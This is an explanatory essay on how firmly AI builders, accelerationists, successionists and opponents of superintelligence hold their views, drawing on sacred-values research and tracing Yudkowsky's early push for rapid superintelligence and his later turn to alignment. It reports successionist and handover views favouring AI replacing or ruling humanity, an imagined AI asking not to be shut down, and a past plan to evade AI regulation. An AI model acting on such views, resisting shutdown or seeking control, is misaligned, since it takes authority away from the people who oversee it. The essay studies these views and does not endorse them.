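# Non-negotiable visions of the future among AI builders and movements

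## The rival visions and what makes a commitment non-negotiable

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Some of them also aim to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. People who build, fund or campaign against these systems disagree about where the work should lead. Some want AI to surpass humanity and eventually take over from it. Others want nobody to ever build superintelligence. Many people hold views in between.

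How firmly people hold such views matters about as much as the views themselves. Pacing, for example, means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development without necessarily stopping it. Someone who hopes AI will one day succeed humanity loses little by agreeing to pacing if they don't much mind whether that happens in 2035 or 2135, but cannot agree to any pacing if they think every year of delay is a wrong in itself. Opponents of AI differ in the same way. A person who fears an accident might accept a slower programme with inspectors, while a person who thinks nobody has the right to build the technology might see the inspectors as accomplices.

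The question matters most for AI insiders, meaning the company staff and leaders, major investors and leading researchers who directly influence AI development. As Zershaaneh Qureshi put it when summarising an interview on the subject, so few people have the skill to build frontier AI that their personal beliefs may end up deciding the outcome for everyone else.

### Five families of view

Transhumanists think people should use technology to go beyond present human biology, for instance to live much longer or think much better. Some of them are also singularitarians, who believe that superintelligence will transform the world and that people should work to bring it about well.

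In arguments about AI, accelerationists think that developers should build it as fast as they can and that slowing them down is wrong. The best-known group is effective accelerationism (e/acc), which the physicist Guillaume Verdon and others began online in 2022. Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) borrows the name but aims to speed up technologies that protect people and hold back those that favour attack or domination.

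Successionists think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants advanced AI to become a "worthy successor", so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place, according to a report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Some successionists even object to alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. They object because AIs could become humanity's moral superiors, according to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, by a journalist who attended one of their gatherings.

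Handover, like succession, ends with AI in charge, but humanity survives and entrusts control of its future to AI. Supporters are called handoverists. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in a guest post for the research group Forethought, argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and change their values as a result. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic expect humanity to hand over authority and think that in many cases it should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, publicly replied that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society. The difference between handover and succession matters in practice because a guarantee of human survival would remove some people's main objection to succession but would not help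 those whose concern is self-rule.

Religious objectors argue from humanity's standing before God, so their case does not depend on a forecast of what AI will do. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, made this kind of argument in November 2026. Mills quotes him as saying that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents." Such objections often take the form of red lines, things that AI must never do or be.

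Opponents of AGI want to stop developers from building it, or from going on to build superintelligence. Many cite existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some also cite the loss of jobs, liberties and dignity. Some want a permanent ban, while others want a conditional prohibition, a ban they would lift under conditions they name.

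One person can belong to several families. According to Mills, Elon Musk expects superintelligence to reduce humans to something "like pet Labradors" and also backs technology to amplify the human brain so that people keep an advantage.

### Sacred values and three kinds of trade-off

Psychologists use the term "sacred value" for a commitment that its holder will not bargain over. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines it as a value that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendental significance, so that its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods or trade it for them. The paper's examples include faith in God, but also secular values such as racial equality and the libertarian's commitment to individual autonomy.

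Other researchers call much the same thing a protected value. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, describe it in economic terms as a good that no amount of another good can replace. For an ordinary good, the smallest payment that would persuade a person to accept a loss is finite and grows with the size of the loss. For a protected value, no payment is enough, even when the loss is tiny. Baron and Leshner point out two problems this creates for anyone who wants to settle a dispute by adding up what people value. One person with an infinite value outweighs everybody else, and two people with opposed infinite values make the calculation impossible. The second problem would arise between a successionist and a prohibitionist if both were absolute.

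The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues classify trade-offs by whether the values involved are ordinary or sacred. A routine trade-off sets one ordinary good against another. *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* (Hanselmann and Tanner, 2008) gives the example of two job offers, one with better pay and the other with a shorter commute. A taboo trade-off sets something sacred against something ordinary, usually money, and people who hold the sacred value find the exchange outrageous. Selling one's vote is a taboo trade-off for most people. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, as when a manager has enough money to make a factory safe for its workers or to stop it polluting the area, but not both.

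Tetlock and colleagues attribute the taboo to the damage done by the comparison itself. On their account, a person who works out what a friendship is worth in dollars is no longer a proper friend. This explains why observers in their hospital experiment thought worse of an administrator who agonised over a taboo choice, but better of one who agonised over a tragic choice. People also find it hard to compare unlike things, but that isn't the source of the taboo, since shoppers compare apples with oranges every week without shame.

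The same decision often fits more than one of these categories. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody has redescribed it as routine or tragic. If the choice of how fast to develop AI is described as "company profits against human survival", it is a taboo trade-off, and hardly anyone will defend the profits. Much the same choice becomes a tragic trade-off when described as "patients who will die without new cures against people who may die in an AI disaster", and reasonable people can weigh it for a long time without disgrace. Accelerationists and their opponents are therefore arguing partly over which description is right.

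### Four marks of a sacred value

The most basic sign of a non-negotiable commitment is that a person won't give it up for any material benefit. In *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman treats willingness to make that trade as a key test. Someone may turn down a million dollars but accept a billion, so researchers tend to ask whether an act would be acceptable however great the benefit. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) asked this of Israeli settlers who all opposed giving up land, and only 46% said no benefit would make it acceptable.

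Sacred values also tend to make people indifferent to the amount at stake. Baron and Leshner note that people with a protected value for forests often say destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) suggest that this is because such values are rules about actions rather than judgements of outcomes. Someone who holds such a value may therefore refuse to destroy one forest even to save several others. Similarly, a person who regards building superintelligence as a forbidden act should object to a careful laboratory as well as a reckless one, and should be unmoved by the argument that a responsible company must build it before a worse one does. Indifference to amount is a fairly loose sign of a sacred value, though, since Baron and Leshner found that fewer people claimed an absolute value when the harm was small or improbable.

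Anger at the offer is a third sign. Tetlock and colleagues describe harsh judgement, contempt and a wish to punish, directed even at people who merely tolerate the proposal. Anger is weak evidence by itself, since a homeowner can be furious at a low bid and still sell for a higher price.

The most telling sign that a commitment is non-negotiable is that offering more money hardens the refusal. With ordinary preferences, more money softens resistance, as bargaining theory predicts. In the experiments of Ginges and colleagues, a material incentive softened participants who merely had a strong preference but increased the outrage of those who held the issue sacred. They did soften, however, when the other side gave up something sacred of its own. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) describes a similar refusal outside the laboratory. The Lakota Sioux, though poor, have angrily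 resisted offers of hundreds of millions of dollars for the Black Hills because they regard their claim to the land as a claim to their identity as a people.

### Commitments that only resemble sacred values

A strong preference can look like a non-negotiable commitment. Its holder may refuse to compromise, loudly and for years, but would accept a good enough offer. For example, a company founder who would accept a year's delay to AI in return for cheap electricity and a government contract does not hold speed sacred, however much they detest delay.

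In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a conditional ban on developing superintelligence. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The ban would end only if scientists reached a broad consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and kept under control, and the public gave its "strong" backing. Unlike supporters of an absolute ban, the signatories have said what would change their position. A company could in principle earn an exemption by meeting both conditions, which do not include payment.

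In practice the boundary is blurry, because the text gives no figure for either condition. A signatory who would reject every conceivable consensus is supporting an absolute ban, even though the wording is conditional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right. So they probably differ a lot on what would satisfy the conditions.

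Some commitments are only presented as non-negotiable, because negotiators gain from seeming unable to give way. Baron and Leshner say that people often use false claims of protected values as ploys. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, argue that deference to sacred values must decline as the stakes rise, because nobody can fund every sacred cause without limit. If they are right, many absolute claims about AI should give way once the sums are large enough. Atran and Axelrod object to taking this reasoning too far. An economist can always say that a person who refuses a fortune is holding out for something worth more, such as glory or eternal life, but that explanation fits any refusal after the event and doesn't help predict it.

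Posturing can also produce sincere conviction. Sloman describes how Iran's leaders campaigned to persuade the population that nuclear weapons were a sacred matter of national autonomy. Whatever the leaders believed, a campaign like that can leave followers with a conviction that the leaders can no longer trade away. Other people sound absolute only because they have not thought about exceptions. Baron and Leshner compare them to someone who agrees that all apples are red. A person may say that no benefit could justify felling a rainforest without having considered a cure for malaria. "Never build superintelligence" and "never slow down" could both be claims of this sort.

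### What different kinds of evidence can show

All of this makes strong language a poor guide to whether a commitment is non-negotiable. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). This is close to a textbook sacred value, a higher good that must not be exchanged for lower ones. Yet in February, according to Mills, Amodei had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". The two remarks are compatible if he separates AI that governs people from AI that carries out tasks, which is how Castro reads him. But we can't tell from the remarks alone where he would draw the line, or what he would do if holding it required great sacrifices.

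Founding documents and religious doctrine are good evidence of a group's public commitments, particularly of whether it allows exceptions, but much weaker evidence about its members. Tetlock and colleagues make this point in economists' terms when they call a community's declared policy an expressed preference, which its actual choices may contradict.

Surveys can show how common a view is, but it is easy to agree with a broad statement of principle. In an American survey that Baron and Leshner discuss, 89% of respondents believed in free speech for all whatever their views, but 29% would let groups like the Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan appear on public television. Baron and Leshner do not call this a plain contradiction, since free speech need not include a television slot. Even so, asking only about the general principle will overstate how many people would apply it without exception.

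Unlike documents or polls, experiments can change the offer and nothing else, which is how researchers detect hardening. But Tetlock and Baron relied heavily on students, and Ginges and colleagues worked with Israeli settlers and Palestinians, so we can only infer that the founder of an AI company would react the same way.

First-hand reports can reveal opinions that people do not express in public. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a successionist event attended by staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The writer was admitted on the condition of naming nobody except the keynote speakers. But attending a talk does not imply agreement, and a successionist event is a bad place to estimate how common successionists are. In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says he thinks they are few but hold very influential positions.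 This is an informed impression from someone who knows the industry, and he gives no count.

Conduct is the hardest evidence to fake, because turning down a real offer means giving something up. But it is scarce, since many people with firm views about AI have never had a serious offer to refuse, and it can mislead. Someone who refuses may be holding out for better terms, and one compromise does not prove that the value was never sacred, because people who break their own absolute rules often regret the act and keep the rule, as Baron and Leshner observe.

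## Experiments on sacred values and what they predict for AI

There are few real offers over AI to study, so most of what psychologists know about refusal comes from offers they invented, on subjects such as organ transplants, forests and the West Bank. The experiments show fairly clearly that some people reject a trade because they object to trading at all, whatever the terms. It is much less clear how many people do so and how long they would hold out under questioning.

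### Anger at the bargain

Tetlock and colleagues began by recruiting 127 undergraduates from campus groups between 1991 and 1994. They selected 90 whose answers to policy questions placed them firmly in one political camp: 12 libertarians, 34 liberals, 30 conservatives and 14 Marxist socialists. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food or a house, and nine that the researchers expected them to find taboo, such as votes, body parts and adoption rights for orphans. Outrage averaged 4.48 out of 7 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the ordinary ones.

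The libertarians hardly objected to any of it, and thought auctioning adoption rights was a good idea. But their written comments were angry about "moral busy bodies" who invent harms to third parties to justify new rules. Twelve students are too few to support a firm prediction, but accelerationists may well be similar. A researcher who asked them only about risks to life might conclude that they hold nothing sacred, even though they would have been outraged by a question about state interference.

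Thinking about a taboo trade also seemed to make people want to campaign against it. Liberals and conservatives who had just read the list were more willing to volunteer against a proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights (5.68 and 5.46 out of 7) than those who heard about the campaign first (4.35 and 4.48). Tetlock and colleagues could not tell whether the list made people feel tainted and want to make up for it, or made the threat seem more real.

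Their hospital experiment also measured how people react to hesitation. Its 228 participants read about a director who could either save Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or spend $1 million on the hospital's other needs. Outrage was lowest, at 1.51, when the director quickly chose Johnny, and rose to 3.43 when he chose Johnny after long thought. When the director had to choose between two dying boys, outrage was lower after long thought (3.18) than after a quick decision (4.37). If people judge AI companies in the same way, an executive who admits weighing safety against revenue will lose trust even after choosing safety. Executives would then have a reason to claim they never weighed the two.

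All of this is evidence about how people judge someone else's decision. An outraged observer might still take the money if offered it.

### How often "never" survives questioning

Most later researchers use a question from Baron and Spranca's *Protected Values* to identify absolutists. Respondents say that an action definitely needs to happen, that they don't object to it, that it is acceptable only if the benefits are great enough, or that nobody should do it however great the benefits. Anyone who picks the last answer counts as holding a protected value. *What's bad is easy* gives the example of a person who won't eat genetically modified food, regardless of the food, its cost or which genes were changed.

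Such rules also tend to be about one's own conduct. According to Baron and Leshner, people with a protected value for forests say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if buying them would not affect the share price or anyone's behaviour. Similarly, an engineer might turn down a job at a frontier AI lab while expecting an equally good engineer to take it.

Baron and Leshner ran seven small experiments to test whether people who rule out an action "however great the benefits" mean it. Each had between 46 and 63 participants, most of them students. In one, 50 students considered 13 actions and ruled them out absolutely in 57% of cases, ranging from 28% for eating tuna from boats that kill dolphins to 90% for a factory dumping its trash in a river. Half the students ruled out raising children's IQ through genetic engineering, which many transhumanists would like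 to see. An interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would justify the actions they had ruled out. They could do so for 53% of their absolute answers but changed only about 10% of those answers as a result.

Questioning had more effect in another experiment, with 63 people. Among those who had to look for exceptions to half the items, the share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on those items but stayed at about 46% on the rest. Likewise, an abolitionist (someone who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence) who admits an exception to one rule may remain just as firm about the others.

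The experiment closest to AI policy asked 49 people to act as a regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Some objected absolutely to a given harm, such as the extinction of a wild plant, saying it was acceptable only if there was no chance of it, or not even then. When the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, these people still approved the wheat in 43% of cases, compared with 86% for respondents without an absolute objection. When the chance of harm was 1 in 10, the rates were 7.5% and 34%. Many people who say that no risk of catastrophe from AI is acceptable would probably tolerate a small enough risk too. But this makes little practical difference if nobody can show that a particular AI project is anywhere near that safe.

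Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". The wheat experiment supports this better than the interviews, in which people kept about nine in ten of their absolute answers. Sloman describes a study with real money that also counts against the conclusion. The political scientist Timothy Ryan offered people extra pay if they let him donate to a lobby group on the opposite side of an issue, and relatively few of those with strong moral convictions accepted.

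The way a trade-off is described affects whether some people will accept it. In an experiment by Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, some participants were readier to sacrifice a value to prevent a loss than to obtain a gain. Accelerationists might therefore persuade more people with "patients will die if we stop" than with "AI will find new cures". However, Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values*, found that framing easily swayed people with few protected values about the environment but did not affect people with strong ones. Tanner and Medin also found that these values were more often duties to act than prohibitions. This fits accelerationists, who feel obliged to build something, better than the usual picture of sacred values as prohibitions.

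Whether people with protected values seem indifferent to numbers depends heavily on how researchers ask. Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, gave 74 undergraduates problems such as whether to open a dam to save 20 species of fish, which would wipe out some species downstream. Half the students named the largest loss downstream at which they would still open the dam. The more protected values these students held, the smaller the loss they would accept (a correlation of −0.57), which looks like a rule against causing any extinction. The other half answered yes or no to losses of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species. In this group, students with more protected values accepted larger losses (a correlation of 0.38), as if they cared more than others about saving as many species as possible.

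Bartels and Medin suggest that asking for a limit draws attention to whether to act at all, while presenting a series of numbers implies that some trade is appropriate. They compare this to selling an heirloom. An owner may be reluctant to sell it at any price but, having decided to sell, will insist on the best price out of respect for the heirloom. So a person who discusses numbers of lives sensibly may still hold a sacred value.

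### When a better offer makes things worse

Ginges and colleagues put these questions to people living through a conflict: 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They classed participants as moral absolutists if they ruled out a compromise however great the benefit. By this definition, 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees were moral absolutists.

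A random third of each group judged a peace deal with no added incentive. In one version, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and a Palestinian state would be created beside it. Another third judged the same deal with an added incentive, in that version $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The remaining third judged a deal in which the other side made a symbolic concession, which reduced the absolutists' opposition.

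The sweetener made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition to the deal, while people with a mere preference became less supportive of violence. Ginges and colleagues argue that a bigger incentive makes it more obvious that somebody is trying to put a price on the sacred thing.

An incentive other than cash also hardened the absolutists' opposition in a second experiment, which offered settlers a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of war or terrorism. This should worry anyone who plans to win over religious objectors or abolitionists by promising that AI will make everybody rich and healthy. Those who see the promise as a bribe could become more hostile than if nobody had made it.

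### Iran's nuclear programme

Iran's nuclear programme is a better comparison for AI than land in the West Bank, which has been holy to many people for a very long time. The programme is a technology and the dispute over it was fairly recent, so it helps test whether only ancient attachments produce this reaction. In the years before 2009, Iran's government presented the dispute as a continuation of the struggle to nationalise the country's oil half a century earlier. Its foreign minister said there could be no compromise over the nation's "inalienable right" to a nuclear capability.

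In *Emerging sacred values*, Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009) put Baron and Spranca's question to 75 Iranians in an English-language online survey. Only eight (11%) said Iran should not stop its nuclear programme no matter how great the benefits, while 52% said stopping would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. Half the sample then considered a deal in which Iran gave up the programme and the United States drastically cut its military aid to Israel. The other half considered the same deal plus $40 billion from the European Union. Among the eight absolutists, those who saw the deal with money predicted less public approval and much more anger than those who saw the deal without it. The money made no difference to the other respondents' predictions. The gap among the absolutists was large, but it rests on eight people who were predicting how other Iranians would feel.

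In a later and much larger study, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,997 Iranians in Farsi. Of these, 1,418 answered questions about nuclear energy and 579 about nuclear weapons. Similar shares held each programme sacred, 14% for energy and 13% for weapons. Participants considered a deal in which Iran and Israel would both end their programmes and surrender their facilities to the United Nations. Some saw the deal alone, some saw it with $40 billion for Iran, and some saw it with a threat of further sanctions if Iran refused.

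The money and the threat had similar effects, so the researchers pooled them. People who held nuclear energy sacred approved less of the deal when it included either one, and expected it to cause more public anger. The result for anger is reasonably solid (p = 0.013). The result for approval (p = 0.041) is significant only because the researchers tested for a change in the direction they had predicted. The pattern remained after they adjusted for participants' suspicion that the deal was a trick. People who did not hold the programme sacred responded to neither the money nor the threat, unlike the non-absolutists in Israel and Palestine, who softened when the offer improved.

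The additions did not backfire when the deal concerned nuclear weapons. Dehghani and colleagues found that Iranians linked nuclear energy more closely than nuclear weapons with religious duty, national value and other countries' respect. The government's rhetoric was also about energy, and many religious leaders had declared the use of nuclear weapons forbidden. (This does not match Sloman's account, in which the leadership promoted weapons as the sacred cause.) The contrast between energy and weapons is uncertain, however, because only 75 participants held weapons sacred and a direct test of whether the two programmes produced different patterns did not reach significance.

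Absolutists were more common inside Iran (15.4%) than among Iranians abroad (10.0%), and in rural provinces than in areas such as Tehran. They were also more religious, more nationalistic and closer to the regime. This fits the idea that official rhetoric made the programme sacred, but people who already felt this way may also have been less likely to emigrate. An experiment by the political scientist Morgan Marietta, which Sloman describes, gives some direct evidence that rhetoric matters. Students who read absolutist arguments about subjects such as gun ownership did not change their opinions, but more of them said the issue was too important for normal democratic politics.

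The Iranian absolutists seem to have cared less about reactors than about what the reactors stood for. AI could acquire the same status wherever people come to see it as a test of national independence or human dignity. Even a small share of people who feel this way could matter a great deal if they are close to decision-makers, as Dehghani and colleagues point out about Iran.

### Moral objections to AI

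Research on AI itself has mostly measured what people find acceptable, not what they would refuse whatever they were offered in return. The widest survey of this kind is *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, by Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025). It covered 100 ways to use or treat AI, and each of 589 Americans rated 12 of them from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons was rated least acceptable, at 1.31, and thanking an AI assistant was rated most acceptable, at 6.01. Participants also ticked which of five qualities applied to each item: risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, or likely to reduce accountability.

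These five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability, whereas risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. So people object to AI partly for reasons other than harm. Nearly everyone who rated a romantic relationship with an AI robot called it unnatural, for example. Some participants may have ticked "unnatural" only because they already disliked the idea, so Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the ticks of people who accepted an item and people who rejected it. The five qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variation.

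The ratings are discouraging for successionists who think AIs could have claims as strong as ours. Participants rated it fairly acceptable (5.24) for an organisation to shut down an AI that says it is conscious and asks to keep existing.

These results don't show how many of the objections are sacred. Even with a score of 1.31 for AI control of nuclear launches, everybody might change their mind if it turned out to prevent accidental wars. People with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting of its uses (a correlation of 0.22). Objections may fade with familiarity, or people who object to AI may simply avoid it.

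*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, comes closer to measuring refusal on principle. Respondents said how much they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. The researchers chose these statements to capture opposition that does not depend on how well the weapons work. To find out who means "never", researchers would have to tell respondents that the weapons kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, and then ask again. The researchers acknowledge that they would need questions of that sort to measure opposition that depends on results.

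### A test for accelerationists and abolitionists

A short questionnaire could borrow the best features of these experiments. It might have four parts.

1. **The opening question.** Abolitionists say how they feel about anyone building superintelligence, and accelerationists how they feel about a government halting frontier AI development for a year. Both choose from Baron and Spranca's four answers.
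2. **Lives.** Abolitionists imagine a superintelligent system that cannot escape control, on whatever evidence they would find most convincing. Its operators will use it to find one treatment and then destroy it. Should they build it if the treatment saves 1 person? What about 1,000, or 1 million? Accelerationists imagine that a one-year halt would prevent an accident that would kill 1, 1,000 or 1 million people. Existing AI systems would carry on with medical research, so no patient would die because of the halt.
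3. **Payment.** Everyone considers the version with 1,000 lives as a formal agreement. A random third see it alone, a third see it with $1 billion for their country, and a third with $100 billion. They rate their support and their anger, and say whether they suspect a trick.
4. **Exceptions.** Anyone who answered "however great the benefits" at the start tries to describe a case that would justify an exception, and then answers the opening question again.

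The assurances in the second part are essential because, without them, an accelerationist could refuse the halt on the basis of an ordinary calculation. They might believe, even wrongly, that a year without new cures would kill more than a million people.

| What lies behind the commitment | As lives rise from 1 to 1 million | As the payment rises to $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| An absolute rule | "No" every time | Support stays at the bottom or falls, and anger rises |
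| A sacred value that can give way to another sacred value | "No" at first, perhaps "yes" at 1,000 or 1 million | Support falls and anger rises |
| A strong preference | "No" at first, then "yes" | Support rises and anger falls |
| A forecast of bad consequences | "Yes" from the start, because the question rules out the feared harm | Little change, since support is already high |
| A slogan its holder has not thought through | "Yes" once the number is large, despite an opening "never" | Support rises, and exceptions come to mind easily |

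The number of lives at which someone gives way doesn't show whether they hold a sacred value or a strong preference. Human life is itself sacred to most people, so a person who gives way at a million may be making a tragic choice between two sacred things, but someone with a strong preference would give the same answers. Only their responses to the payment distinguish them. It would also be wise to ask half the respondents for the smallest number of lives that would change their mind, instead of giving them three numbers, since Bartels and Medin got opposite results from two formats.

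Each respondent sees only one offer, so the payment part can show whether a group hardens but not whether a particular person does. The hypothetical questions also can't be used to tell whether a negotiator is bluffing. Researchers could use Ryan's method to help with this, by offering respondents real money for permission to donate to the other side, for instance to a campaign for a halt if the respondent is an accelerationist.

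### How far the results carry over to AI

Participants in the conflict experiments had nothing to gain or lose by their answers. Settlers could not really accept $1 billion a year for the country, and people may refuse hypothetical money more readily than real money. The offers also came from an enemy or from outside powers, in disputes where many participants had grown up with violence or humiliation. An AI researcher considering a regulator's proposal is in a much calmer position and may react more like Baron and Leshner's students than like a refugee.

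The experiments suggest that when an AI movement treats its cause as sacred, some members, quite possibly a minority, will probably harden their positions if someone offers money or threatens penalties, while others will bargain or drop an absolute claim when given a good counterexample. It is much harder to tell which group a particular founder or campaigner belongs to.

None of these researchers sampled AI insiders, and it would be hard to test enough of them. Suppose that 30% of the people who hold a value sacred would support an agreement without money attached, and only 15% would support it with money. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, a researcher would need about 120 such people for each version, or 240 in all. If such people are as rare among insiders as they were in Iran, that means surveying about 1,700 insiders. Interviews may be more practical. Atran and Axelrod describe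 interviewing leaders in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict as well as surveying the public, to compare the leaders' responses with their constituents'.

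## How transhumanists split over speeding up AI or making it safe

Some people who shaped the AI field also left written records of how their commitments changed. The most detailed is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who at 17 wanted superintelligence as soon as possible and now campaigns for a halt. He started out among the transhumanists of the 1990s, who already disagreed about how dangerous the future would be.

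### The Extropians

Many of those transhumanists called themselves Extropians, after "extropy", their word for a system's intelligence, vitality and capacity for improvement. In *The Principles of Extropy*, José Luis Cordeiro, a former director of the movement's Extropy Institute, dates the philosophy to 1988.

In July 1996 the institute's president, the philosopher Max More, posted *The Extropian Principles*, a statement of the movement's beliefs, to its email list. More (1996) looked forward to unlimited lifespans, migration into space and an eventual merger between people and their machines. He listed AI as one of many technologies, alongside genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom).

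Max More wanted fast progress, and called on Extropians to answer "Forward! Upward! Outward!" when others said "enough is enough". He also favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but he thought people should judge the risks for themselves, without the state imposing its own view of what was safe. This works reasonably well for someone testing a drug on their own body, but it gives little guidance about a technology whose failure would kill other people.

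More tried to keep his principles from becoming dogma. In the next version, More (1998) wrote that he was not offering "absolute truths or universal values" and recommended "bargaining over battling". His objection to coercion came closest to a sacred value. In 1996 he called coercion unacceptable even for the "good of the whole". This recalls the libertarian students in Tetlock's experiment, who tolerated almost any sale but resented interference. Yet More revised this part too. In October 1998 he told the list, in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, that he had replaced the principle of "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society". The new text endorsed the rule of law but remained sceptical of coercive politics.

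### Yudkowsky's case for haste

In November 1996, in a post headed *Sites*, Yudkowsky told the Extropians about one of his web pages, which gave the interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" By the singularity he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He took the idea from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, who thought the world would "pass beyond our understanding" after this point. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Yudkowsky recalled that when he read Vinge's sentence, he knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

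Eugene Leitl, another Extropian on the list, was less confident, and suggested in August 1999 that the times might become "too interesting for monkeys to survive". Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: Singularity?* that this was untrue, because a self-improving AI with access to a nanotechnology laboratory would finish its work before anyone had time to panic.

Yudkowsky (2000) argued in *The Singularitarian Principles* that humanity should hurry to build superintelligence. He expected that people would sooner or later build either a superweapon, probably using nanotechnology, or a superintelligence, which could at least have a conscience. Delay would not remove this choice, and people would keep dying in the meantime, at a rate he put at 150,000 a day. His four grandparents were all alive, and he wanted them to survive. He also argued that governments could cause a long delay only by coercion,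 which would drive the work into secret programmes run by rogue states or terrorists.

Better evidence could overturn any of these forecasts, but Yudkowsky also held views that seem less open to it. He thought that all of humanity might share the goal of creating superintelligence even if everyone knew it would exterminate humanity, including him. Dying to create something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age. He also opposed any ban on nanotechnology, although he expected the technology to cause a short planet-wide war. His reasons were largely practical, since he thought a ban would fail and regulation would spread to AI. But he admitted that he and his friends had inherited from libertarian science fiction a strong dislike of suppressing any technology.

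In January 2000, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed a "seed AI" that would repeatedly redesign itself, getting better at it each time, until it surpassed people. Yudkowsky wanted it built by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. The plan called for rich supporters in Silicon Valley and no interference from politicians. He was prepared to fight any attempt to regulate AI, to evade the regulations if they passed, and to move the project to Australia or even China.

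In July 2000 Yudkowsky and his supporters created the Singularity Institute, which planned to build the seed AI with a private research team. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a review of Yudkowsky's forecasts, the researcher Ben Garfinkel quotes a 2001 prediction that the AI would surpass humans "probably around 2008 or 2010". Neither this AI nor the nanotechnology Yudkowsky feared had arrived by 2010.

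### How Yudkowsky came to separate intelligence from goodness

The plan rested on a belief that any superintelligence would work out what was right and then do it. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky reconstructed his 1997 argument for building one. His argument was roughly that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that case gives no reason for or against building a superintelligence. If life does have a meaning, philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, so we need something smarter to find it. By this reasoning, anyone who objects that the AI would kill everybody must think either that killing everybody is right or that nothing is right.

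The mistake is to assign a value of zero to building a superintelligence if life has no meaning of this kind. A superintelligence that found no universal reason to do anything might still kill people who would much rather live. Let *q* be the probability that life has such a meaning, *V* the value of having a superintelligence act on it, and *L* the loss from those deaths. Without the loss, the expected value of building a superintelligence is *qV*, which is positive however small *q* is. Including the loss makes it *qV* − (1 − *q*)*L*, which can easily be negative.

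Yudkowsky began to notice this in 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he recalls wondering whether some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, the institute's first funder. Yudkowsky did not want to take Atkins's money for a project that might disregard Atkins's wish to live, so he started designing a fallback morality for the AI. He expected this to be a small fix, but it grew into the book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), on how to design a benevolent or "Friendly" AI. Most researchers would now call this problem alignment.

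For a while he treated friendliness as a precaution. He thought a builder should choose a design known to be friendly over one that might not be, but he wasn't sure a superintelligence could devote itself to something as pointless as making paperclips.

Yudkowsky became sure in 2002 that a smarter AI would not necessarily have better goals, according to *My Naturalistic Awakening*. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which produces complicated designs without foresight. He was also writing a story about an imaginary device that forced particular outcomes. All three steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities, but natural selection and the device do so without anything like human motives. Yudkowsky concluded that a powerful AI needs a model that predicts the results of its actions and a rule for ranking those results, known as a utility function. The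 rule could be anything. Making the AI smarter would improve its predictions, and so help it get whatever the rule ranked highest, but would not improve the rule.

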